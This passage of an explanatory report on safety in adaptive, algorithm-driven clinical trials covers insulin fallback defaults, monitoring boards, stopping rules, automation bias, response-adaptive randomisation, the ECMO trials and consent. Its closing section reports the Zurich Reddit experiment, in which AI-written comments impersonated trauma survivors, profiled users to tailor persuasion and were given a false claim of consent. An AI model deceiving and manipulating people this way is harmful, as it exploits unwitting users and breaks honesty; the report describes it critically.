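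Poor records could also prevent investigators from learning why someone was hurt. In one HeartSteps trial, the algorithm sometimes had to choose before recent step counts had arrived, so it used estimates. The system did not log these estimates and later overwrote them with the real counts. Ghosh and colleagues explain that researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm made those decisions. If the same thing happened with blood sugar readings, a dose might look right or wrong for the true level in the records, which would not show the different number the algorithm had used.

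### The Tandem Mobi recall

A safety response can itself be dangerous. In the Tandem Mobi recall described earlier, false blockage alarms made insulin pumps suspend delivery, and the manufacturer reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

*Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) dates the FDA's notice to November 25, 2026. Newsroom America reports that Tandem recommended removing the affected pumps from use and issued new instructions for all other Mobi pumps. The FDA rated the recall as its most serious type. It had given the same rating to an earlier Mobi recall, which the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* dates to November 5, 2025.

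This alarm fault occurred in a marketed device, not in a trial, and the notice doesn't list a learned policy as a cause. We also can't calculate how often the fault hurt people, because the reports don't include the number of pumps in use. But the recall is a reason for trial designers not to assume that stopping treatment is the cautious response to every fault.

Suspending delivery does the user little harm if the tube is blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway, but if the alarm is false, it cuts off a working supply. The user also has to respond before treatment restarts, and someone who is asleep or already confused may not do so.

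### Choosing a default when doing nothing is dangerous

The safest default can change as a failure goes on. Suppose an insulin system loses its glucose sensor and can either continue the person's usual background insulin or stop it. The risks below are invented.

| Length of the failure | Chance of serious harm if background insulin continues | Chance of serious harm if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 0.02% |
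| 8 hours | 1% | 10% |

Stopping insulin is ten times safer if the failure lasts one hour, but ten times more dangerous if it lasts eight. The system usually can't predict how long a failure will last. One solution is to pause insulin for a short, fixed period and then return to background insulin, unless there is a specific reason to think the person's glucose is low. The right length depends on the person and on how much insulin is still active, so clinicians should set it before the trial.

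An intervention that the person has already used safely is often the best default. When t:slim X2 pumps were recalled because they could misjudge glucose trends, users were told to turn off the automatic adjustment immediately, according to an FDA record. They could keep using the pump, which would deliver insulin according to their own programmed profile. This avoids both stopping insulin and choosing a dose at random. Users were also told to carry backup supplies in case the pump itself failed.

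A preset dose can also be unsafe, because it may be too high during exercise and too low during an illness. Participants need to know when automatic corrections have stopped, as in the iLet fault described earlier, or they may not take over checking their glucose.

Similar reasoning leads to different defaults for other interventions:

| Intervention | Effect of a 50/50 fallback | A better default | Remaining danger |
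|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing reminder | A few unnecessary or missed prompts | None needed, though a stored schedule also works | Very little |
| Counselling for opioid misuse | Half of those who urgently need a live call don't get one | Calls from staff, starting with the people last known to be at high risk | Someone whose risk has risen since the last report |
| Insulin | Overdoses for some people and too little for others | The person's own background dose, with an alarm and backup supplies | Exercise, illness, or an alarm that nobody hears |
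| Adaptive brain stimulation | Abrupt, arbitrary changes in stimulation | A constant setting that the person has already tolerated | A setting that no longer suits them, or damaged hardware |

Handing control to a person is a good default only if enough staff are available. A server failure can affect every participant at once. If one nurse has to call 70 participants and each call takes ten minutes, the last participant will wait more than 11 hours. A trial that relies on staff as its fallback needs enough staff to handle a failure of the whole system, or a device that can keep every participant safe during the wait.

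The default also has to work without the parts that might fail. A pump that has lost its connection cannot read a dose limit stored on a server, and a fallback that shares the algorithm's memory can crash with it. The pump should therefore store the preset dose and its limits itself. Before anyone uses the system unsupervised, the team should disconnect the sensor, shut down the server and remove a participant from the list, checking each time what dose the pump delivers and whom it alerts. They should repeat these tests with as many simulated participants as the trial will enrol, because several of the faults in Oralytics and MiWaves appeared only under full trial conditions.

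## Who watches the participants, and when is a trial stopped?

An algorithm can harm people even when its software runs without faults, so somebody has to watch the participants' health as well as the system. An independent board reviews results for the whole group, usually a few times a year at most. Between its meetings, safety depends on the study team and, in some trials, on clinicians who approve the algorithm's choices.

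### What a monitoring board sees

A data and safety monitoring board consists mainly of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the trial. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), it is often the only group that can compare the treatment arms while a trial is running. This matters because many serious events would happen without the treatment. One heart attack among older participants proves little, but more heart attacks in one arm than another may mean that the treatment is causing them.

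The FDA advises giving the board summaries of serious adverse events for each arm, along with results on effectiveness, so members can weigh harm against benefit. Members don't normally review every adverse event. They can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial, lower a dose, exclude people at higher risk or tell participants about a new danger.

An adaptive trial may have no arms to compare, as in Oralytics, where the algorithm chose prompts for every participant. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, criticised the draft for seeming to overlook trials without control arms. The draft mentions them only briefly. To judge harm in such a trial, a board needs either an expected rate of events without the algorithm or the record of choices and probabilities described earlier.

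### Why periodic review is slow

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) requires the safety monitoring boards for its trials to meet at least once a year. NIMH's *Policy Governing Independent Safety Monitors and Independent Data and Safety Monitoring Boards* (2015) leaves "real-time clinical management" to the study team. Riskier trials get more frequent reviews. The UNC Lineberger cancer centre's guidelines, *Data and Safety Monitoring Committee*, provide for monthly reviews of adverse events in dose-escalation trials and a full review every three months.

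In three months, an algorithm that updates weekly changes its policy about 13 times, and a controller that doses insulin every five minutes makes more than 26,000 choices for each participant. Trella and colleagues therefore argue that algorithms that learn online need real-time monitoring as well as a board.

A participant may also finish before the board meets. Patients in Ying and colleagues' insulin trial took part for only five days each. But recruitment lasted almost a year, so a board could still have protected later patients. For short trials, the FDA suggests an independent monitor or a pause before each increase in dose. An adaptive trial could similarly pause before each policy update.

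*Design and preliminary report of a randomized phase IIb clinical trial* describes a cancer vaccine trial in which a safety committee met weekly in the early stages and whenever a participant had a serious adverse event, while the board met yearly. The committee was not independent, because two of its members were the trial's lead investigators.

### A stopping rule

Boards often agree in advance on a number of serious events that would make them consider stopping. Suppose that 2% of participants would have a serious event during a trial even if the algorithm did no harm. The chance that three or more of the first 40 have one is

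1 − 0.98⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁹ − 780 × 0.02² × 0.98³⁸ ≈ 4.6%.

Three events would therefore be unusual enough to justify pausing the trial and investigating. But a count below three is weak evidence of safety. If the algorithm raised the risk to 5%, the count would still stay below three 68% of the time. Even at a risk of 10%, it would do so 22% of the time.

Real stopping rules have similar weaknesses. *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* is the plan for a trial in which 30 people with a rare disease stop taking their drug. The team checks for serious events after every five patients. The rule stops the trial 9.6% of the time if the true rate of serious events is 6%, and only 44% of the time if the rate is twice that.

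### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Checking more often finds harm sooner, but each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for harm. Suppose the team in the first example checks after every participant and stops whenever a count that high would have less than a 5% chance of arising at the expected rate. It would stop after one event in the first two participants, two in the first 18 or three in the first 40. The chance of a false alarm by participant 40 would be about 10%, compared with 4.6% if the team checked only once, at participant 40.

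Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a two-arm trial in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* and found that checking the data 20 times without correction raised the false positive rate to 13–15%. With suitable correction, the rate was about 2.5%. They were testing whether a treatment worked, but repeated checks for harm have the same problem.

One solution is to set stricter limits at a few scheduled looks, but *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) points out that evidence arriving between looks may not affect decisions until the next one. Another is to keep a running score that a team can check at any time. Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013) describe one such test in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, which compares an acceptable risk with an unacceptable one.

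In this example, a 2% risk of a serious event is acceptable and a 10% risk is unacceptable. The score starts at 1. Each participant who has a serious event multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, and each participant who doesn't multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. The trial stops if the score reaches 20. If the true risk is 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it.

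| Rule | False alarm by participant 40, if the risk is 2% | Harm detected by participant 40, if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One check, after participant 40 | 4.6% | 78% |
| A check after every participant, uncorrected | 10% | 82% |
| A running score that must reach 20 | 1.7% | 62% |

The running score gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most harm. Boards usually demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, as the FDA notes, so extra false alarms may be acceptable when the intervention is strong. They matter less if an alarm leads to a review instead of automatically ending the trial. In *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a multiple sclerosis trial, investigators consider whether to continue after three serious events among 28 to 44 patients, or four among 45 to 61.

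### When the policy changes during the count

The calculation for the first 40 participants assumes that they all face the same risk. That may not hold if the algorithm updates its policy, because events before and after the update occur under different policies.

Suppose the first 20 participants complete the trial under one policy with no serious events, and the next 20 complete it under an updated policy with three. At the expected rate, the chance of three or more events is 4.6% among all 40 participants but only 0.7% among the last 20. Pooling the two groups therefore makes the new policy look safer than it is. If all three events had happened before the update, the pooled count could stop the trial because of a policy no longer in use.

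The running score has the same weakness. After 30 participants without an event, it has fallen to about 0.08. Even if a bad update then injured every later participant, the score would reach 20 only after four injuries, whereas a fresh score would reach it after two. But restarting the score with every update adds another chance of a false alarm each time, and with weekly updates these chances add up.

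Counting events separately for each policy is also difficult, because an Oralytics participant experienced about ten weekly policies and a delayed injury may result from a policy that has since changed. For a strong intervention, the team could keep each policy fixed until enough people have used it for the board to judge its safety. The board would then know which policy it was judging, though the algorithm would learn more slowly.

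### Withdrawing one participant

A trial can be safe enough to continue but too dangerous for one of its participants. NIMH's *Data and Safety Monitoring Plan Writing Guidance* asks researchers to describe in advance any events that would prevent a participant from continuing the intervention. In an insulin trial, for example, a participant who has one episode of severely low blood sugar could go back to their previous treatment until a doctor has reviewed the case.

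Withdrawing someone from the algorithm's control shouldn't end their follow-up. The person still needs care, and the board needs to know whether they recover. An algorithm that learns online also needs to count the event as a bad result, or withdrawals will distort its learning, as dropout does.

Remote monitoring can lead to a participant's withdrawal before serious harm occurs, but only if someone acts on the data. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, patients wore continuous glucose sensors but could not see the readings. Doctors based treatment decisions on finger-prick tests before meals and at bedtime, not on the sensor readings. The trial also used the finger-prick tests to count dangerous glucose levels, so it could have missed a brief low at night.

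### When answers suggest suicide risk

The main published guidance on this problem is *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020). Nock, Kleiman and colleagues twice surveyed researchers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, and counted agreement of at least 70% as consensus.

The experts agreed that staff should review answers at least every weekday and respond within 12 hours of learning that someone is at imminent risk. Automated messages are enough at low or moderate risk, but a person should contact anyone at high risk. Researchers should also collect contact details for someone close to each participant and warn participants not to rely on the study to keep them alive. The experts opposed excluding or removing people because of their suicide risk.

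These are minimum standards, and they allow long delays. If a participant reports a suicide plan at 6 p.m. on Friday, staff who start work at 9 a.m. on Monday will read it 63 hours later. They could then take another 12 hours to respond and still follow the guidance.

No formal update seems to have replaced the statement. Kleiman, who co-wrote it, still cites it in a later talk, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of suicidal ideation and behavior in trials*. In data he presented, about a third of participants' ratings of suicidal thinking differed by a full standard deviation from their ratings four to eight hours earlier. Such rapid change seems to favour a fast response, but Kleiman warns that intervening immediately every time can stop people from practising their coping skills and expose them to unnecessary treatment.

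The experts did not agree on what counts as high risk, and studies use very different thresholds and response times. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, a rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 for the urge to kill oneself alerted staff, who were to phone within 12 hours. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, any rating above 4 out of 6 raised an alert, and staff contacted the participant within 15 minutes. The *SIMON* study had no real-time response, partly because there was no agreed way to determine risk. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* (2026) found that more than half of the studies it covered gave no detailed account of their safety procedures.

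The consensus statement covers monitoring people but not algorithms that choose their support. In an adaptive trial, a high-risk answer from a participant should override the algorithm's choice and bring in a clinician, because the algorithm might otherwise explore by sending no support. Prolonged silence from a participant should also prompt a call.

Experts were divided on whether monitoring studies need a board. About a third saw no need for one, about half wanted one only in studies that recruit people because they are at high risk, and the rest wanted one in every study. A board can only review the events that reach it, so *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, a 2025 study plan, records any significant rise in suicidal thinking as an adverse event.

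### Does a doctor's approval protect the patient?

In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of the algorithm's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The rate could be this high because the recommended doses were good and careful doctors had little reason to change them, or because busy doctors approved almost everything without checking it closely.

The adoption rate doesn't show how reliably the doctors caught dangerous doses. It would be the same if eight of the 760 doses were dangerous and the doctors changed exactly those eight, or if 40 were dangerous and they changed eight and missed 32. Patients' average glucose control was about as good as under senior doctors, which suggests that most of the advice was sound, but an average can't show whether the doctors would have caught a rare dangerous dose.

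Ten doctors rated the system 4.4 out of 5 for safety and 4.2 for saving time, but their ratings don't show how carefully they checked its advice either. A doctor could save time by checking good advice quickly or by hardly checking it. A lower adoption rate, such as the 90.2% in the RL-DITR trial by Wang and colleagues, wouldn't prove that doctors checked better, because they may have received worse advice.

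To learn whether doctors accept an algorithm's recommendations because the advice is good or because they check it poorly, researchers could mix deliberately wrong doses with the real recommendations and see which ones doctors reject. They could use simulated patients, or a live system that blocks the planted doses from reaching anyone. Careful doctors would reject most of the wrong doses and accept most of the right ones. If they caught 59 out of 59 planted errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share they miss would be about 5%. The test should include plausible mistakes as well as absurd ones, because plausible mistakes may be the hardest to catch. The clinicians whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed were more likely to trust recommendations that matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling".

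The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a test of this kind in breast imaging, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

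More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a randomised simulation, more training strongly protected doctors against undue reliance on AI, but the study included only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a language model swayed physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably reduce this bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

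*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial, is more encouraging. Cardiologists usually caught the model's false statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors with its help. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, which excludes any they didn't notice.

These experiments show that a doctor's approval is not enough evidence that a recommendation is safe. None of them involved insulin, so they can't show how many bad doses the doctors in Ying and colleagues' trial would have missed.

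Clinicians also cannot approve every choice a fast system makes. If 70 participants each receive a new insulin decision every five minutes, a clinician would have to approve 20,160 decisions a day, which would take 56 hours at ten seconds each. In such a trial, clinicians can realistically approve only the dose limits and the policy updates.

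## Does adapting to results protect participants, and what must they be told?

A monitoring board can stop a trial once the evidence of harm is strong. Response-adaptive randomisation uses weaker evidence to change each new participant's chance of getting each treatment as results come in. Thompson sampling is one form of it. Statisticians and ethicists have disagreed for decades about whether the method protects participants, and they still do, though they have mostly considered trials that randomise each patient only once.

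### The case for adapting

In a trial with two equal groups, half the participants get the worse treatment, even if early results clearly favour the other one. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reports the arguments for adapting allocation to results before criticising them. Pullman and Wang compare the last patient to join a trial with equal groups, who has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, with the first patient treated after the trial ends, whose chance is much higher. Palmer argues that 9:1 odds in favour of the treatment that looks better so far are better for participants than even odds.

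This argument matters most when many of the people with a disease are in the trial. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts coronary artery disease, where nearly everyone who could benefit is outside the trial, with a rare childhood cancer, where a large share of patients may be in it. Heart patients as a whole benefit more from a reliable answer than from slightly better treatment of the participants. With the rare cancer, how well participants are treated has a large effect on how well patients do overall.

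Robertson and colleagues simulated trials in which one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. In the table, a "large imbalance" means the group on the worse treatment was larger than the other by more than a tenth of all patients in the trial.

| Method | Successes among 200 patients | Chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment | Successes among 654 patients | Chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment |
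|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% | 220 | 4% |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 61 | 1% | 199 | Close to zero |
| Always the better treatment (impossible in practice) | 70 | None | 229 | None |

Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain in the smaller trial and almost three-quarters in the larger one. The play-the-winner rule, which shifts the odds more gently, was much less likely to favour the worse treatment but gained very little.

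### Unlucky starts and unequal groups

Some simulated trials went much worse than the average. In one in 40 of them, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to at least 191 of the 200 patients. If success meant survival, about nine more patients would die than with equal groups. A fixed trial that randomises patients in balanced blocks can't produce such an imbalance.

The danger shrinks as the difference between treatments grows. When the better treatment worked for 45% of patients instead of 35%, Thompson sampling was less likely than coin tosses to give many more patients the worse treatment. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) applies this pattern in an algorithm that decides when to adapt. The algorithm draws a plausible success rate for each option from the data so far. If the two rates differ by less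 than a preset threshold, it tosses a coin, and otherwise it uses Thompson sampling. Choosing the threshold is an ethical decision as well as a statistical one, because a difference of two percentage points hardly matters for toothbrushing but matters a lot for deaths.

Unequal groups also make a trial less informative for its size. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, and a trial with equal groups would need *N* people, a trial that gives the better treatment to a share ρ of participants needs

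*N* / [4ρ(1 − ρ)].

Suppose a trial with an equal split needs 400 people (*N* = 400), of whom 200 get the worse treatment. A 2:1 split favouring the better treatment needs 450 people, of whom 150 get the worse one. A 9:1 split needs 1,111, of whom 111 get the worse one. Sim warns that an adaptive trial can put more people on the worse treatment than a fixed one because it has to be larger. In this calculation, a constant split favouring the better treatment doesn't have that effect. But if the 9:1 split favours the worse treatment, 1,000 people get it. Even when the split favours the better treatment, the trial takes much longer, and patients elsewhere have to wait for the answer.

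Equal groups aren't always the most informative, however. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the split that gives a trial of fixed size the most statistical power assigns the first treatment a share of

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / [√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))],

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two success rates. If they are 90% and 70%, this gives the better treatment to only 40% of patients. The most efficient way to learn would then be to treat most participants worse.

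Changes over time can also make a treatment look better than it is. If later participants are healthier and the algorithm already favours one treatment, that treatment gets more of the healthy people. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of 100-patient trials in which neither treatment was better. With one strongly adaptive method, the false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% when success rates climbed by 24 percentage points during the trial. Methods that adapted less were hardly affected. Statistical corrections exist but make real differences harder to detect.

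### Papers and replies

Korn and Freidlin restarted the debate in 2011. According to *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*, they argued, as did Yuan and Yin, that adaptation may offer little over a fixed ratio unless the new treatment is substantially better. Berry disagreed, and Lee, Chen and Yin used extensive simulations to argue for a middle position. Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu also wrote a reply, which remained unpublished until *A historical note* made it public in January 2026.

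Berry has argued that adaptation is most useful in trials of several treatments. But when Wathen and Thall (2017) simulated trials with five treatment groups in *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, several common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal randomisation to identify the superior treatments. Robertson and colleagues reply that such studies test variants of one method, and that other methods can match or exceed the statistical power of equal randomisation. Some of them develop adaptive methods, but their table includes the results most damaging to Thompson sampling.

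In 2020, Proschan and Evans advised against response-adaptive randomisation, and Villar, Robertson and Rosenberger replied that this advice was too general. In April 2025, a workshop in Cambridge brought together 113 people, including statisticians, ethicists, regulators and patients. The resulting paper, *Adaptive versus Fixed Designs in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025), argues that neither design should be the default and that every team should justify its choice. A fixed trial also exposes people to risk for nothing if it rests on a wrong assumption and ends without an answer.

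### Early participants and equipoise

Participants who join early help to improve later participants' odds of getting the better intervention. The first few have roughly even odds, so they are no worse off than in a fixed trial with equal groups, but they gain nothing from the adaptation. Palmer responds that tomorrow's patients are always treated better than today's as medicine progresses. Sim objects that investigators choose a trial's design and so must justify how it distributes benefits. Participants can't all avoid the disadvantage by joining later, because somebody has to go first and the sickest may be unable to wait.

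An algorithm like the one in Oralytics randomises the same person many times, so an early participant may benefit from their own data a few weeks later. That benefit is enough to make up for a few useless prompts early on, but not for an overdose.

There is a deeper disagreement about equipoise, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes it acceptable to randomise patients. Saxman argues that the first results disturb equipoise, so investigators then knowingly give some patients a treatment they believe is inferior. Royall concludes that if evidence is strong enough to lower the odds of assigning a treatment, it is strong enough to stop using that treatment. London argues that equipoise depends on disagreement among informed experts, which early results seldom end. On this view, if it would be reasonable to simply give a patient either treatment, it is also acceptable to choose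 between them at random, whatever the odds.

London's argument is more convincing, but it depends on every option being one that some informed clinicians would choose for this patient at that moment. Two units of insulin may meet that test at 9 a.m. but not at 10. An ethics committee's judgement at the start of a trial can't cover thousands of decision points, so the investigators have to build the test into the rules that remove dangerous options.

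### The ECMO trials

The most famous adaptive trial, published by Bartlett and colleagues in 1985, tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. It enrolled newborns who the investigators thought had at least an 80% chance of dying with conventional care.

The investigators used the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and each draw decides one infant's care. If the infant survives, the investigators add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other. The first infant got ECMO and survived, which left two balls for ECMO and one for conventional care. The second infant got conventional care and died, which made the odds 3:1 in favour of ECMO. All ten remaining infants got ECMO and survived.

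If every infant on ECMO survives, the chance of ten such draws in a row is

3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13 ≈ 23%.

So the rule could easily produce a comparison group of one infant. A single death is very weak evidence about conventional care, because even a treatment that saves 95% of infants fails one in 20.

Ware and Epstein complained that, if the two treatments had been equally good, this design would have declared ECMO superior half the time. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, answered that their figure averages over results that never occurred. He thought the trial, combined with earlier records, already showed that ECMO saved lives.

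In a second trial, which began in February 1986, Ware and his colleagues randomised infants until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later infants the other. Four of the ten infants assigned to conventional care died, compared with none of the nine assigned to ECMO. Of the next 20 infants, all given ECMO, one died. Robertson and colleagues describe the design as fixed randomisation, while *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* calls it adaptive.

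Berry thought the second trial should never have taken place, because its investigators already expected more deaths with conventional care. He also showed that the stopping rule could favour the treatment with the lower survival rate. If four of the first six infants on conventional care and three of four on ECMO had died, the trial would have switched everyone to ECMO.

Berry also objected to the consent procedure. The investigators randomised the infants before seeking consent and didn't tell the parents of those assigned to conventional care that ECMO existed. Ware considered this ethically justified. Berry replied that nobody should withhold potentially life-saving information from a person who could use it, and that most parents would have chosen ECMO.

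The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial, published in 1996, settled the medical question with equal randomisation. Of 92 infants assigned to conventional care, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. The organisers stopped recruitment early because the difference was clear. If the death rate in the conventional-care group had matched that in the ECMO group, about 24 fewer infants would have died.

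The 1985 rule served its own participants well, but it produced too little evidence to convince other doctors, and infants in the later trials were harmed partly as a result. Some of those trials might have happened anyway, and the 1985 design was an extreme one. Investigators can avoid a comparison group of one patient by giving the first patients equal odds of each treatment, as a later trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine did.

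### An opioid trial rerun in simulation

*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) used data from a real trial to estimate what adaptation would have changed. The 2001–2002 trial compared buprenorphine-naloxone with clonidine for opioid withdrawal. Treatment succeeded if the patient gave an opioid-free urine sample after 13 days. Among patients treated in hospital, it succeeded for 59 of 77 (77%) on buprenorphine-naloxone and 8 of 36 (22%) on clonidine.

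In the simulation, 360 patients arrived over 30 weeks. For each one, an algorithm chose a drug, and the program then copied the outcome of a randomly selected real patient who had taken that drug. Results reached the algorithm two weeks later, so it typically made about 24 choices before receiving the first result. Kuleshov and Precup repeated this 1,000 times for each method.

| Method | Patients given clonidine | Successful treatments |
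|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 180 | 154 |
| Four bandit algorithms | 14 to 38 | 228 to 241 |

The bandit algorithms also led to fewer side effects and fewer dropouts, and the difference between the drugs was still statistically significant. Kuleshov and Precup conclude that adaptation would have successfully treated at least 50% more patients. That figure overstates the benefit, because the real trial gave buprenorphine-naloxone to two patients for every one on clonidine. At the simulated success rates, a 2:1 split would have produced about 185 successes, which reduces the advantage to between 23% and 30%.

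The case also suited adaptation unusually well because one drug was far better, and earlier studies had already suggested this. Identifying the better treatment is much harder for an algorithm when the rates are 25% and 35%, as in the simulations by Robertson and colleagues. The simulated patients didn't change over the 30 weeks, so the test left out time trends.

Fast results also helped. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* notes that adaptation works only if early outcomes arrive quickly and reliably predict the final ones. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes an adaptive design but still says a conventional trial is preferable when outcomes take a long time to appear. A clean urine test after 13 days doesn't show whether a patient relapsed or overdosed three months later, so an algorithm that learned only from the test could shift patients towards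 a drug with worse long-term results.

### Consent to a policy that will change

Investigators can't tell a participant in week 1 what the algorithm will choose in week 10, but they can describe the options, the limits and how the algorithm learns. Participants then consent to a procedure for choosing treatments, and they need to know the worst it could do to them as well as what it will probably do.

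| What to explain | Toothbrushing prompts | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| The options | A prompt or no prompt | Any dose up to a stated maximum |
| The goal | Better brushing without too many prompts | Glucose in the target range, and how heavily dangerous lows count |
| The role of chance | Every prompt has a 20% to 80% chance of being sent | Whether the algorithm ever tries a dose that doesn't look best, and how far it may go |
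| Changes to the policy | Every Sunday, using everyone's data | Which settings can change, how often and within what bounds |
| A system failure | A stored schedule or a coin toss | The person's usual background dose, with an alarm |

Consent forms should explain exploration in plain words. A form could say that the program will sometimes choose an option that looks worse for the participant, because the result may help it choose better for them or for others. "The program learns what works for you" is misleading if the algorithm learns one policy for everybody, as in Oralytics. If investigators keep a minimum probability of choosing each option for statistical reasons, participants should know that too.

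Many people in trials believe staff choose each treatment to suit their individual needs, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. Meurer and colleagues suggest that adaptation brings trials closer to what participants expect. Sim thinks it makes the error worse, because the odds of getting each treatment depend on average results, not the person's needs. Assignment is even harder to explain when the algorithm uses personal data. Oralytics, for example, set the odds partly by how well someone had been brushing, then chose at random.

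Sim argues that results strong enough to change the odds are strong enough to share with new and existing participants. In Oralytics, that would have meant about ten updates for each person. The updates would also reveal interim results, and people who learned that they were on the less favoured treatment might leave, which would weaken the comparison. *Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* (2017) describes the same conflict between respect for participants and the integrity of a trial.

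A workable compromise is to describe the range of possible policies at the start and ask for consent again if the trial goes outside it. A new option, a higher maximum dose or a different reward would require fresh consent, but an ordinary weekly update would not. Researchers should tell participants about new evidence of danger at once, even if doing so damages the trial. This only works if the range is narrow enough for consent to be meaningful, and a statement such as "The program may change your treatment in any way" is too broad.

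### Refusing one intervention

If participants can refuse an intervention only by leaving the trial, some will accept interventions they don't want, and others will leave and lose help they do want. A participant may be happy with recorded calls, for example, but not want to talk to a counsellor. In the PowerED opioid trial, 46 of 228 patients asked for fewer calls. In the ABC4D insulin trial, participants turned down about a fifth of the suggested meal doses.

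If a participant refuses an option, the software can remove it from that person's set, just as it would if a safety rule excluded it. Participants could also refuse exploration and always get the option that currently looks best. Researchers would learn less from them but would still get data from others. If nearly everybody refused exploration, the ethics committee should ask whether the trial was acceptable.

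Investigators have to record refusals in order to respect them, but it is harder to decide whether the algorithm should also learn from them. Suppose a live call improves a patient's score by ten points and a recorded call improves it by five, but half of all patients refuse the live call and get nothing. If each refusal counts as zero, offering a live call improves scores by five points on average, the same as a recorded call. An algorithm that breaks ties in favour of the cheaper option would then stop offering live calls, even to patients who want them and would benefit twice as much from them. If patients who refuse get the recorded call instead, offering the live call improves scores by 7.5 points on average, so the algorithm would keep offering it.

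An algorithm that leaves refusals out of its data learns only from people who say yes. It is better to record the offer, the answer and what the person received, and to estimate acceptance separately from benefit. But an algorithm rewarded for acceptance might learn to make offers late at night, when people are too tired to object. Participants should know beforehand if the algorithm will learn from their refusals, and it shouldn't use those refusals to find ways of wearing people down.

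Someone who leaves may also want their data removed. In a trial like Oralytics, deleting those records could keep them out of the next weekly update, but it couldn't undo choices already made for other people under earlier policies.

### Agency when the device acts on the brain

A person can ignore a phone message, but an implanted stimulator acts without the person approving each change, sometimes within seconds. It may also change the mood or judgement the person would use to decide whether to object. Someone who feels unusually confident after an adjustment may not be able to tell whether the device caused it, and may see no reason to complain.

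In *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, Mourad (2026) proposes a system that would keep users in a mental state that suits their work. Mourad distinguishes this from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it, because the proposed system selects the action. The stated aim is to give people control over their own best states, subject to consent and reversibility. The proposal has no supporting data, and a system could still misjudge what a good state is. As Mourad notes, a reminder can restore focus when a person's attention is drifting but break it when they are already concentrating.

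Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians, eight of whom stressed that AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it. One clinician said that patients rarely show concern about the algorithm's transparency. This is only a clinician's impression, and patients who don't ask how the algorithm works may still care a great deal about who can switch it off.

Participants cannot consent to each adjustment at this speed, so they need control over the limits. While they are well, they could state which changes in mood or behaviour they would not accept and name a relative who may report them. They should also be able to refuse the adaptive mode and keep the treatment, by returning to a constant setting they have already tolerated. Switching the device off completely may be a poor alternative, because symptoms can return, and removing it requires surgery.

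### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and reward comments that change their mind. The team's accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

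One version of the system adapted its replies to each user. A language model estimated the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another used this profile to write the reply. The model's instructions reportedly included the false claim that the users had given informed consent. A draft paper reported success rates three to six times those of human commenters.

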